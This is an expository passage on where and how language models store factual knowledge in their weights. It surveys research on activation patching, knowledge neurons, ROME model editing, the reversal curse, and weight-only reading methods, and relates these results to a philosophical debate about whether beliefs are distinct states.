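Activation patching tests how later weights use an activation. It gives no direct information about how earlier weights produced it, so the helix experiments could not distinguish a rotation from a table. Switching off a neuron is closer to a test of the weights, because setting nᵢ to zero for every input has the same effect as deleting the output row vᵢ from the file. This can identify weights that affect the output, but it doesn't show what those weights store.

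Finding that out requires examining the weights themselves. Feucht and colleagues partly did this by comparing the neurons' output rows with the circles. Anyone who already knows the circles' directions can tell which period a neuron serves by reading its row from the weight file, without running the model. But the researchers got those directions from probes trained on activations, so they had to run the model first.

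An intervention can also put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Goodfire describes a small network that predicts pictures of a car on a hill and represents the car's position along a curve. Moving the network's activations in a straight line from one position to another produced garbled pictures, and sometimes the car jumped to a third position that the line crossed. A failed straight-line intervention is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a quantity. If an intervention works only at ten times the natural strength, it also provides only weak evidence of how the network normally uses the quantity.

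At least for sums, a network does not need to store the answers. If its weights can add any two numbers represented in the right code, it can compute 95 from 36 and 59 when needed. But it cannot calculate Karl Popper's birth year, 1902, from his name, so a network that gives the right year must have stored something specific to him.

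## Where factual knowledge sits in the weights: evidence from locating and editing

Philosophers were debating whether neural networks could store each fact as a separate item when the networks were still tiny. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that one kind of network has no separate state for any of its beliefs. Researchers can now come close to testing that argument experimentally by rewriting single facts in a language model's weights.

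### Beliefs without separate states

People ordinarily assume that someone can gain or lose one belief at a time. In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. In another, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume that one of them, or both, did. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity, meaning that each belief is a distinct state, has a meaning, and can have an effect on one occasion and none on another.

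Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network that seems to have no such states. It had sixteen inputs, four hidden units and one output, and it learned to classify sixteen sentences as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Every answer depended on many of the same weights, and no part of the network stood for a single sentence. Another network, trained on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", had different weights throughout. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them do not exist, but they took no position on whether it does.

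The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks because Ramsey and colleagues trained the second one separately, and training can arrive at different weights even for the same sentences. A fairer test would start from the first network and look for a change that adds "Fish have eggs" and leaves the other answers unchanged, as weight editing does.

A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knows the addresses can still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a network might store beliefs in a similar hidden code, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They rule out activations as this code because activations disappear when the network stops processing a sentence, whereas a belief, such as that kangaroos are marsupials, can last for years. They also reject lasting dispositions to produce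 certain activations. The same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions, so they see no way for one disposition to contribute to an inference while another doesn't.

In a reply, *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel give a counterexample to this last step. They argue that the weights encoding one belief can be active without every other belief encoded in those weights being active too. The outer-product memory described earlier also shows how this is possible. In the thousand-dimensional example, Popper's key uses all the weights, but it retrieves his own fact at full strength and a typical other fact at only about 3 per cent.

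Popper's part of that matrix covers every weight, and so does everyone else's. This seems as distributed as storage can be, which counts against one possible defense of the original argument, that anything with its own causal role is not truly distributed. It is still an open question whether trained networks store facts in parts of this kind.

### One fact on its way through the network

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

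The first experiment prevented the last position in the prompt from attending to certain earlier positions, across several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the rest of the prompt in earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation, "is owned by", before information about the subject.

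Meanwhile, the vector at the subject's last token changes. To see what it contained, the researchers multiplied it by the model's final matrix and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, the top tokens in GPT-J included "music", "piano" and "composition". They then measured the share of the top fifty tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which reached nearly half by the upper layers. For the average of the subject's embedding rows, the share was only 4 per cent in GPT-2, so most of these associations came from later weights. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

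A list of associated words falls short of a set of facts. "Violin" also appeared for Busoni, but we can't tell from the word alone whether he played the violin or wrote for it. The answer being sought was usually not near the top of the list. In cases where attention later extracted it, its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000.

Attention heads then extract the right answer. In 68 per cent of the prompts for GPT-2, the model's eventual answer was the top token in attention's update to the last position in at least one layer, compared with 31 per cent for MLP updates. In 30 per cent of the attention updates with the answer as top token, a head's weights already linked one of the subject's tokens to that answer. These links, found by multiplying weight matrices together, were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds.

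This picture partly fits the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues, in which the subject's vector holds all the answers and the rest of the network only selects one. They prove that attention can select the answer without any MLP, using one head for each relation. But GPT-2's heads seem to store some answers as well as select them. The fact that Apple owns Beats Music could be stored partly in the early MLP layers and partly in a head in a much later layer.

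### Neurons as keys and values

The idea that MLP layers look up facts comes from the formula for such a layer, in which neuron i has an incoming pattern kᵢ and adds a multiple of vᵢ to the layer's output. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether people could interpret these incoming patterns. They randomly picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a sixteen-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, they found the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and a graduate student looked for something these had in common.

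The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers it was more often a shared subject, such as television shows. To read the values, the researchers multiplied each vᵢ by the output matrix and took the top token. In the upper layers, this token matched the word that followed the text that most activated the neuron up to 3.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.0004 per cent of the time, so the match rate is well above chance, but the token was still wrong for the great majority of neurons.

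The 25 strongest examples also make neurons look more selective than they are. Between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical piece of text, so an average neuron must be active on a similar share of all texts, but the students saw only the texts that activated it most strongly. The layer's output also combined many neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases its top token was not the top token of any single neuron. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of". A single neuron may therefore store a stock phrase, but these results give little reason to expect that one stores Popper's year of birth.

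The interpretation is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and describes the layer as a possible module for retrieving knowledge.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is \_\_", they gave each neuron a score:

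score = a × the average slope of P as the neuron's activation rises from 0 to a.

Here a is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer, "Dublin". A neuron scores highly if raising its activation from zero to a greatly increases P. To discard neurons that respond only to the wording, the researchers repeated this with several phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most phrasings.

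Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact in BERT, out of nearly 37,000. That average is largely a result of their method, because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Some of the neurons the method finds are therefore tied to a relation in general, such as "capital of", rather than to a single fact.

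Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. The neurons affect the answer, but most of its probability remained without them, so they do not contain the only copy of the fact.

Dai and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts. If t is the embedding of the old answer and t′ that of the new one, they changed each selected neuron's output row to

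new vᵢ = vᵢ − t + 8t′.

The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when random neurons were changed. This success rate is modest, and the factor of eight makes it hard to interpret, because adding a large multiple of the vector for "Paris" to a neuron that is active on a question will push the answer towards Paris, whatever the neuron stored before.

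### Writing one fact into a whole matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the entire second matrix of an MLP layer as one associative memory. To choose a layer, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and then restored single activations from a normal run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15's output vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

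Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a fact in three steps. To move the Space Needle to Paris, an editor would:

1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "The Space Needle", and average the activations of the layer's neurons at the last token. This gives the key k\*.
2. Search for a vector v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
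3. Replace the layer's second matrix W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The matrix C records how strongly each pair of neurons is active together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the new fact is in place. For any other key k, the output changes by

Λ × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k),

which is zero if the two keys do not overlap once C has corrected for the neurons' usual correlations. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

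The two-number store for Popper and Nina Foch shows how this works. With the numbers halved, so that multiplying by a key gives a year directly, the store is W = (1913, −11). Popper's key (1, 1) gives 1902 and Foch's key (1, −1) gives 1924. If an editor wants Popper's year to be 1912, the error is 10, and the formula adds (5, 5) to the store, giving (1918, −6). Popper's key now gives 1912, and Foch's still gives 1924. The edit changed both stored numbers, neither of which is a birth year, but it changed only one fact. Facts can therefore be in complete superposition and still be edited separately, as long as the editor knows the keys and they don't overlap.

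GPT-2 XL is a harder case because its keys overlap and the edit changes all ten million weights in the matrix. Meng and colleagues tested the edit on 7,500 false statements. The table shows, as percentages, how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one, how often it did so when the question was reworded, and how often it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects, such as other sights in Seattle.

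| Method | New answer | Other wording | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Further training, small changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary training either damaged similar facts or produced changes that did not carry over to new wording, while ROME largely avoided both problems. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change the field the model gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan. Human readers found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models trained with only small changes to their weights.

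This looks like the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument, but two details of the method are evidence against a separate, readable record for each fact. First, the key comes from the subject alone, so the Space Needle's city, height and architect would all share it. The layer returns a bundle of properties for that key, so the search for v\* needs a penalty to protect the other properties. Second, whoever makes the edit doesn't know how to write "Paris" in the layer's format. The search finds a vector that works by testing it in the running model, and nobody has to be able to read the result.

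### Editing where the fact is not

A successful edit would be better evidence about storage if it worked only where the fact was stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 factual prompts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer mattered, then used ROME to edit it at nine layers. If ROME overwrites a stored record, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates the record.

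Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where people normally edit this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, yet edits within that range worked on them.

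Hase and colleagues' result calls for some caution because ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer they tried except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But they found much the same with other editing methods, with stricter measures of success, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these versions, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation, with the highest figure when the editing method, like tracing, used a noisy version of the subject.

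Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can override information that other layers supply. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition in layer 6 can outweigh what layer 17 adds later. They also point out that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs, whereas editing shows which weights could change the answer.

An edit can override an old fact without locating where the model stored it, which weakens the case that ROME found a hidden code. ROME shows that a matrix already full of knowledge can accept a new, fairly separate fact, but not that training stored the old facts in the same way.

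ROME adds a column multiplied by a row, so it adds a multiple of the same vector to every row of the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to work out which layer someone has edited, and uses the edited matrix to identify the relation involved. This also suggests that a ROME edit looks different from the facts already in the matrix, since it should otherwise be much harder to spot.

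### How edits spread and fail

Changing a fact should also change the facts that depend on it. If the Space Needle were in Paris, for example, its visitors would pay in euros. Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested thousands of such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They found that editing methods often failed to produce these consequences, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A fact that can be edited without changing its consequences is in a sense stored separately from them, but this separation is a defect of the edit.

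In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues reported that single edits succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier evaluations. Much of the difference arose because the earlier evaluations gave the model the correct beginning of the answer while checking the rest. When the researchers made successive edits to the same model, the editing methods failed badly within 1,000 edits.

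This is roughly what one would expect of a memory with overlapping keys, because each edit slightly changes the output for every other key and the changes add up. A single ROME edit in GPT-2 XL reduced the score for similar subjects by less than three points, but ROME was never intended for large numbers of edits. Later methods spread the changes over several layers.

### Facts that work in one direction

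Meng and colleagues noticed that their edits worked in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is in a new city did not change which landmark it named for that city, so each fact had to be edited separately. Ordinary training can have the same limitation. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts in which a description came before a name, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but almost never produced the description from the name.

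The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Models could answer in both directions when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure concerns what training puts in the weights.

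An associative memory would fail in the same way. Training on the first sentence changes what the weights return for the key "composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" but has little effect on what they return for "Uriah Hawthorne". Golovneva and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* by also training on text in reverse order, which in effect stores each fact twice. Models that reason in writing can also sometimes work around the problem by listing candidates and checking each one in the direction they were trained on. This makes the failure less visible in current models, although the stored fact still isn't reversible.

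A fact can be stored explicitly even if the network can retrieve it in only one direction. A printed telephone directory lists numbers explicitly, but finding a number's owner in it is slow. The outer-product memory is easier to reverse. Its matrix W turns Popper's key into his value, and the transposed matrix Wᵀ turns the value back into the key, with similar interference. An analyst with a copy of the weights could multiply by Wᵀ, but the network only multiplies by W. The reversal failure therefore shows what the network can retrieve, and much less about what an analyst could recover.

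### A lookup without readable steps

In Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to follow a lookup neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They traced much of the route from name to answer. The first layers combine the tokens of the name, the next few MLP layers add the sport to the vector at the last name token, and attention heads carry it to the answer. A linear probe could read the sport from that vector. The researchers also reduced the lookup to five MLP layers, which identified the right sport 86 per cent of the time.

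They could not explain how those five layers do it. The computation seemed to be spread over many neurons and several layers, with no intermediate result they could interpret. Their tests went against a simple hypothesis that some neurons each respond only when a particular first name and surname occur together, and then add that person's sport.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the task itself may explain this. Addition has regularities that a network can exploit, so it has intermediate values such as the last digit. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network can memorise the connection without meaningful steps in between. Recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays also takes very little information, at most about 2,400 bits. The five layers have more than 250 million weights, nearly all of which must also do other things.

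This search covered only one model and one kind of fact, and its failure doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. The failure is still informative because the target was easy. The team knew the layers, the inputs and the three possible outputs, and could run the model as often as they liked.

### Is a year stored as a quantity?

A network could store Popper's year of birth in two ways, because years, unlike sports, have a natural order. His entry might contain a *quantity*, a value on a scale where 1903 is close to 1902. Or it might contain a *link* to the tokens that spell the answer, in which case 1902 and 1903 would be as unrelated as baseball and basketball.

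Heinzerling and Inui found directions in Llama 2 that seem to encode a quantity, since pushing the activations along one of them moved the stated year steadily from 1902 to 2012. But the quantity they could read from these directions was too imprecise to give the exact year. An R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of 0.3 standard deviations (the square root of 1 − 0.91), or about nine years if the birth years were spread evenly over a century. Seven weighted sums would then place Popper's birth near the start of the twentieth century but could not distinguish 1902 from 1908. The model itself gives the exact year, so it must have more information, either in directions the regression missed or in other layers.

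Llama 2 also has no token for 1902 because it writes numbers one digit at a time. A link from Popper to 1902 would have to lead to a 1, then a 9, a 0 and a 2. A rough quantity is enough for the first two digits, and perhaps the third. The last digit needs something more precise, which could be a circular representation with period 10 or a plain association between Popper and the digit 2. It seems quite possible that the model stores the era as a quantity and the exact year as a link.

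The distinction is less sharp in models with tokens for three-digit groups. The embedding rows of those tokens follow a regular wave pattern, so a link to the token "190" also leads to a code for the number 190.

None of this evidence comes from weights. Meng and colleagues did not study numerical knowledge, and ROME as it stands could not show whether years are stored as quantities or arbitrary labels, because it searches for a new v\* for every edit and would find one that produces "1912" in either case. A better experiment would find v\* for many different years, fit a formula to these vectors, and use it to write a year not among them. If the model then gave that year, and its answers also treated Popper as younger than someone born in 1905, the layer would be able to use a quantity. To learn how training had stored the original year, one could add a little noise to the matrix. Errors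 of a year or two would suggest a quantity, while errors scattered over the century would suggest a link to an arbitrary label.

Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether a push adds a fixed amount or one that depends on the property's usual range, and whether there is a more specific direction that would change a birth year without changing the year of death. They suggest limiting side effects while searching for directions, as ROME does when it searches for a value.

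### The four tests

Facts in weights are easy to recover by asking the model questions, but much harder to recover with little work. After the early MLP layers have run, an analyst can read an athlete's sport with a linear probe and estimate a year of birth from a few weighted sums. Before that, the analyst has no key to look up. Even ROME, which treats a layer as a simple memory, has to run the model to get a key and then search for a value. The links that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2's attention heads are an exception, though they cover only a minority of the answers.

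The evidence that networks use what these methods find is stronger. Blocking attention to the subject, switching off early MLP layers and suppressing knowledge neurons all reduce the probability of the right answer. But none of these experiments isolates the storage of a single fact. Switching off ten layers destroys much more than the fact, and suppressing four neurons leaves most of the right answer's probability intact.

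The most direct test of Ramsey and colleagues' argument is whether one fact can be changed without changing others, and the results are mixed. If they meant that shared weights make it impossible to change one belief alone, they were wrong. ROME can usually change one answer with little effect on similar subjects, and in the two-number store the separation is perfect. In real models, though, the separation is approximate and gets worse as edits accumulate. Editors also seem to add new facts over old ones, so a successful edit doesn't show that training stored each fact as a distinct state. For example, an editor could probably make the model give Popper's birth year as 1912 without finding where it stored 1902.

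## Reading stored values from the weights alone

Even ROME depends on running the model. In a stricter test of explicit storage, an analyst gets the weight file, the list of tokens and the program, but no text to run through the model. If she can then find Karl Popper's birth year with little work, the weights hold it explicitly for her. Few methods fully meet this standard, because most use text to find the important directions before examining the weights.

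### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

Geva, Schuster and colleagues interpreted a neuron's output row v by multiplying it by the model's final matrix, which an analyst can do from the weight file alone. If eₜ is the vector that this matrix holds for token t, then

score(t) = v · eₜ,

and the highest-scoring tokens are those the neuron makes more likely. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the final matrix is like a probe whose classes are the tokens. Training has already fitted this probe, so the analyst needs no labelled examples.

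Suppose that vectors have three numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens: "inch" (1, 0, 0), "cm" (0.9, 0.1, 0), "piano" (0, 1, 0) and "violin" (0.1, 0.9, 0). A neuron with the output row (2, 0, 0) gives them scores of 2, 1.8, 0 and 0.2, so it appears to promote units of length. The row (2, 2, 0) gives all four tokens a score of 2 because it mixes two topics. The row (0, 0, 3) gives them all zero and looks empty, although a later layer could convert the third number into the vector for "violin". With a real vocabulary, every direction gives at least some tokens a nonzero score, but the projection is still reliable only for information already in the output format.

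Dar, Geva and colleagues (*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, 2022) extended this method to all the weight matrices of GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, so the projection also shows which tokens a neuron's input weights resemble. For an attention head, they combined the weights that read from one position and write to another into a single matrix W, and calculated eₛ · Weₜ for pairs of tokens s and t, where eₛ and eₜ are the tokens' embeddings. A high score means attending to one token promotes the other. Some heads linked parts of words, while others linked tokens related by gender or geography.

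They also searched the weights by topic. They averaged the vectors for "cm", "kg" and "inches", and ranked every neuron by the dot product of its row with this average. This found rows related to measurement without running the model.

Many of these successes are selected examples. Dar and colleagues chose the heads by hand from 384. The neurons they showed had an incoming pattern and an output row that shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, which was true of only about 5 per cent of neurons. Their comparison of two BERT models trained from different random starting weights is better evidence. When they projected both models' weights onto the shared vocabulary, each layer in one model tended to match the same layer in the other. Without the projection, the matches looked random.

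The method mostly finds topics, such as months or organs, rather than facts. Popper's birth year is especially hard to find, because no row of the final matrix stands for his whole name.

### Separating the topics of one neuron

Most neurons serve several topics, like the row (2, 2, 0). An analyst could note the top tokens, cross them out and look at the next ones. When Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B, it did no better than chance at identifying what activates a neuron. Their own method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to the neuron's vector that strongly affect only a few tokens. It measures this with

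kurtosis = the average over all tokens of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴.

ROTATE searches for a direction with high kurtosis at a small angle to the original vector, then masks the tokens that stand out. It does this fifty times without running the model. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, but ten tokens out of 50,000 contribute 32 to the kurtosis if they lie twenty standard deviations from the mean.

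The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model described each direction and wrote some texts that fitted the description and some that did not. In Llama, the fitting texts activated the neuron more strongly in 71 per cent of cases in one layer and 58 per cent in the other. The figures for Gemma were 46 and 47 per cent, and chance was between 17 and 25 per cent. The search for directions used no data, but the descriptions were based partly on texts that matched each direction.

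Removing a direction from a neuron's incoming weights reduced the neuron's activation almost to zero on texts assigned to that direction, and barely changed it on other texts. Part of this result follows from the method, because the researchers assigned each text to the direction that best matched its activation. The test on output rows is more convincing. The researchers inserted a row into the model and had the model translate it into words. Removing one direction from the row made that direction's top tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent, while removing a different direction made them slightly more frequent.

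This method improves our ability to read the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model, but its output is still lists of related words. If many neurons each contribute a little to the answer "1902", the year may not stand out in any of them.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives up the weights-only standard to get features that are easier to interpret. It starts with features that a sparse autoencoder has found in activations and projects them onto the weights that read and write them. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the resulting tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

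### Codes made of positive and negative weights

In small networks, an analyst can sometimes recover the entire rule a network has learned. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied networks that compute Boolean formulas, whose inputs are all either true (1) or false (0). They begin with a network designed by hand. Inputs x₃ and x₆ both have a weight of 1 to neurons 4 and 10 and a weight of 0 to all other neurons. Each of these two neurons also has a constant of −1, called a bias, and computes

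max(0, x₃ + x₆ − 1),

which is 1 only if both inputs are true. Neurons 4 and 10 are the code for "x₃ and x₆". To read it, an analyst takes the column of weights for x₃ and looks for another column with the same pattern. The bias then shows which operation the neurons perform, since a bias near 0 would turn "and" into "or".

Training produces similar codes. A network with sixteen inputs and sixteen hidden neurons was trained on a formula that was true whenever both members of any of eight pairs were true. Among the neurons that raised the output, x₃ and its partner x₁₁ both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Neuron 4 also helped encode three other pairs. The inputs x₃ and x₄, which were not partners, shared only neurons 0 and 4, so together they produced a much weaker signal. In neurons that lowered the output, partners tended to have weights of opposite sign, so these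 neurons responded when only one of the two was true.

To recover the formula, Adler and colleagues ignored the signs and matched each column with the column it correlated with most. This found almost every pair when the network had seen enough examples to learn the formula well. The pairs are in superposition, each spread over several neurons, yet a short, fixed computation recovers them from the weights. Information stored in superposition can therefore still be explicit. But the analyst needs to know which input each column belongs to and that the formula consists of pairs.

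The rule she recovers may also differ from the one that generated the training data. When the formula required at least one member of every pair to be true, the network learned the equivalent rule that no pair could have both members false.

Codes also have limited capacity. For formulas made of four-input conditions, errors began to accumulate once there were as many conditions as hidden neurons.

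The researchers went furthest beyond explicit formulas with a simple vision task. A network received a row of 128 pixels, each on or off, and had to detect whether any four neighbouring pixels were all on. On average, about thirteen neurons coded for each possible position of the four pixels. Using these codes to interpret the first layer's activations gave the exact set of positions 83 per cent of the time, even though training had only required a yes or no. But the task is still Boolean, because the answer is yes if pixels 1 to 4 are all on, or pixels 2 to 5, and so on.

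Language models are harder to decode because their inputs pass through an embedding table and they have many layers. Adler and colleagues solved the embedding problem in a small network. The first weight matrix looked random, but multiplying it by the embedding table revealed the codes. For deeper layers, they propose working out the features of one layer and using them to decode the next, but they have no general method for getting past the nonlinear function between layers. They suggest that a sparse autoencoder might help, though training one requires activations, not just weights.

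### Splitting a matrix into simpler parts

A more basic problem is that the same matrix can be the sum of different sets of parts. For example,

(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ = ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ.

Both sides equal the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The left side looks like a memory with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the right side looks like one with the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), the keys for Popper and Nina Foch in the two-number store. The matrix alone doesn't show which keys the network uses. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make this point about weight matrices in general and argue that activations are needed to choose between the possible decompositions.

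Parameter decomposition uses the model's behaviour to make this choice. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which split a whole network into components that add up to the original weights. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, the next version split each matrix into smaller parts and trained a function to predict which parts matter for each input. For one matrix, the decomposition is

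W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + a small remainder.

Each part responds to one direction v and writes one direction u. As few parts as possible should matter for any input, and each part should be as simple as possible. Removing any or all of the unimportant parts, fully or partially, should leave the output unchanged. If two parts have large effects that cancel, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the method has to count both as important.

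Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. During training, their version searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They decomposed every matrix except those for input and output tokens. Of the 38,912 available parts, about 10,000 were used, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. In a separate test, they varied the number of available parts eightfold, but the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the method does not simply divide the model more finely when more parts are available.

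Many parts have recognisable roles. For example, one part in an attention layer is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another is active on the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Most attention parts span several heads, which would make them hard to find by studying one head at a time. The researchers also used the decomposition to edit how the model predicts emotions.

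The reconstruction is far from exact. The full model's loss, or average prediction error, was 2.71. Keeping only the parts marked as important raised the loss to 2.94, about the same as the original model's after 12 per cent of its training. A short search for harmful removals found ones that changed the output moderately, but a longer search found ones that destroyed it.

This method does not pass the strict test, because finding the parts requires running the model on a large amount of text. Even a measure of how strongly two attention parts interact, which Bushnaq and colleagues designed to depend on the weights alone, needed one fact from the data, the usual sign of each part's activation. The same limitation appears in the score that Cao and colleagues use to link parts in successive layers:

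interaction = (average activity of the first part when the second is in use) × (u₁ · v₂).

The product u₁ · v₂ can be computed from the weights alone and shows whether the second part could read what the first part writes. Checking whether both parts are ever active together requires running the model on data.

Cao and colleagues tied each part to a feature in the activations and trained the parts of each matrix to reproduce that matrix's output. This let them work on larger models, though for their main comparison they decomposed only one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They gave a language model five texts, four in which one part was active and one in which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For the Gemma matrix, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time with parts from their method and 20 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, with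 parts from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work in another way, by looking only for the parts that process a chosen set of texts. That set could in principle include texts about Popper. The parts researchers have described so far mostly deal with grammar and broad topics, and it is unknown whether a single birth year would have its own part.

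### Separating memorised from general directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate weights that store particular passages from those that do more general work. Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. If a model has memorised a passage word for word, a small change in certain directions stops it from reciting the passage correctly, so the curvature for that passage is high. Different passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions looks almost flat when curvature is averaged over a large body of text, while directions that matter for many texts stay curved.

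For each matrix W, the researchers recorded the incoming activations and the gradients, which show how changes in the matrix's output would affect the loss. They found the main directions vⱼ of the activations and uᵢ of the gradients, with strengths μⱼ and λᵢ, and rewrote the matrix as

W = the sum of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The curvature of each term is approximately λᵢμⱼ. They kept the terms with the most curvature, which together made up as much as 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two matrices in each of three MLP layers in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The table shows how much of its original performance the model retained on different tasks.

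| Task | Performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16 |

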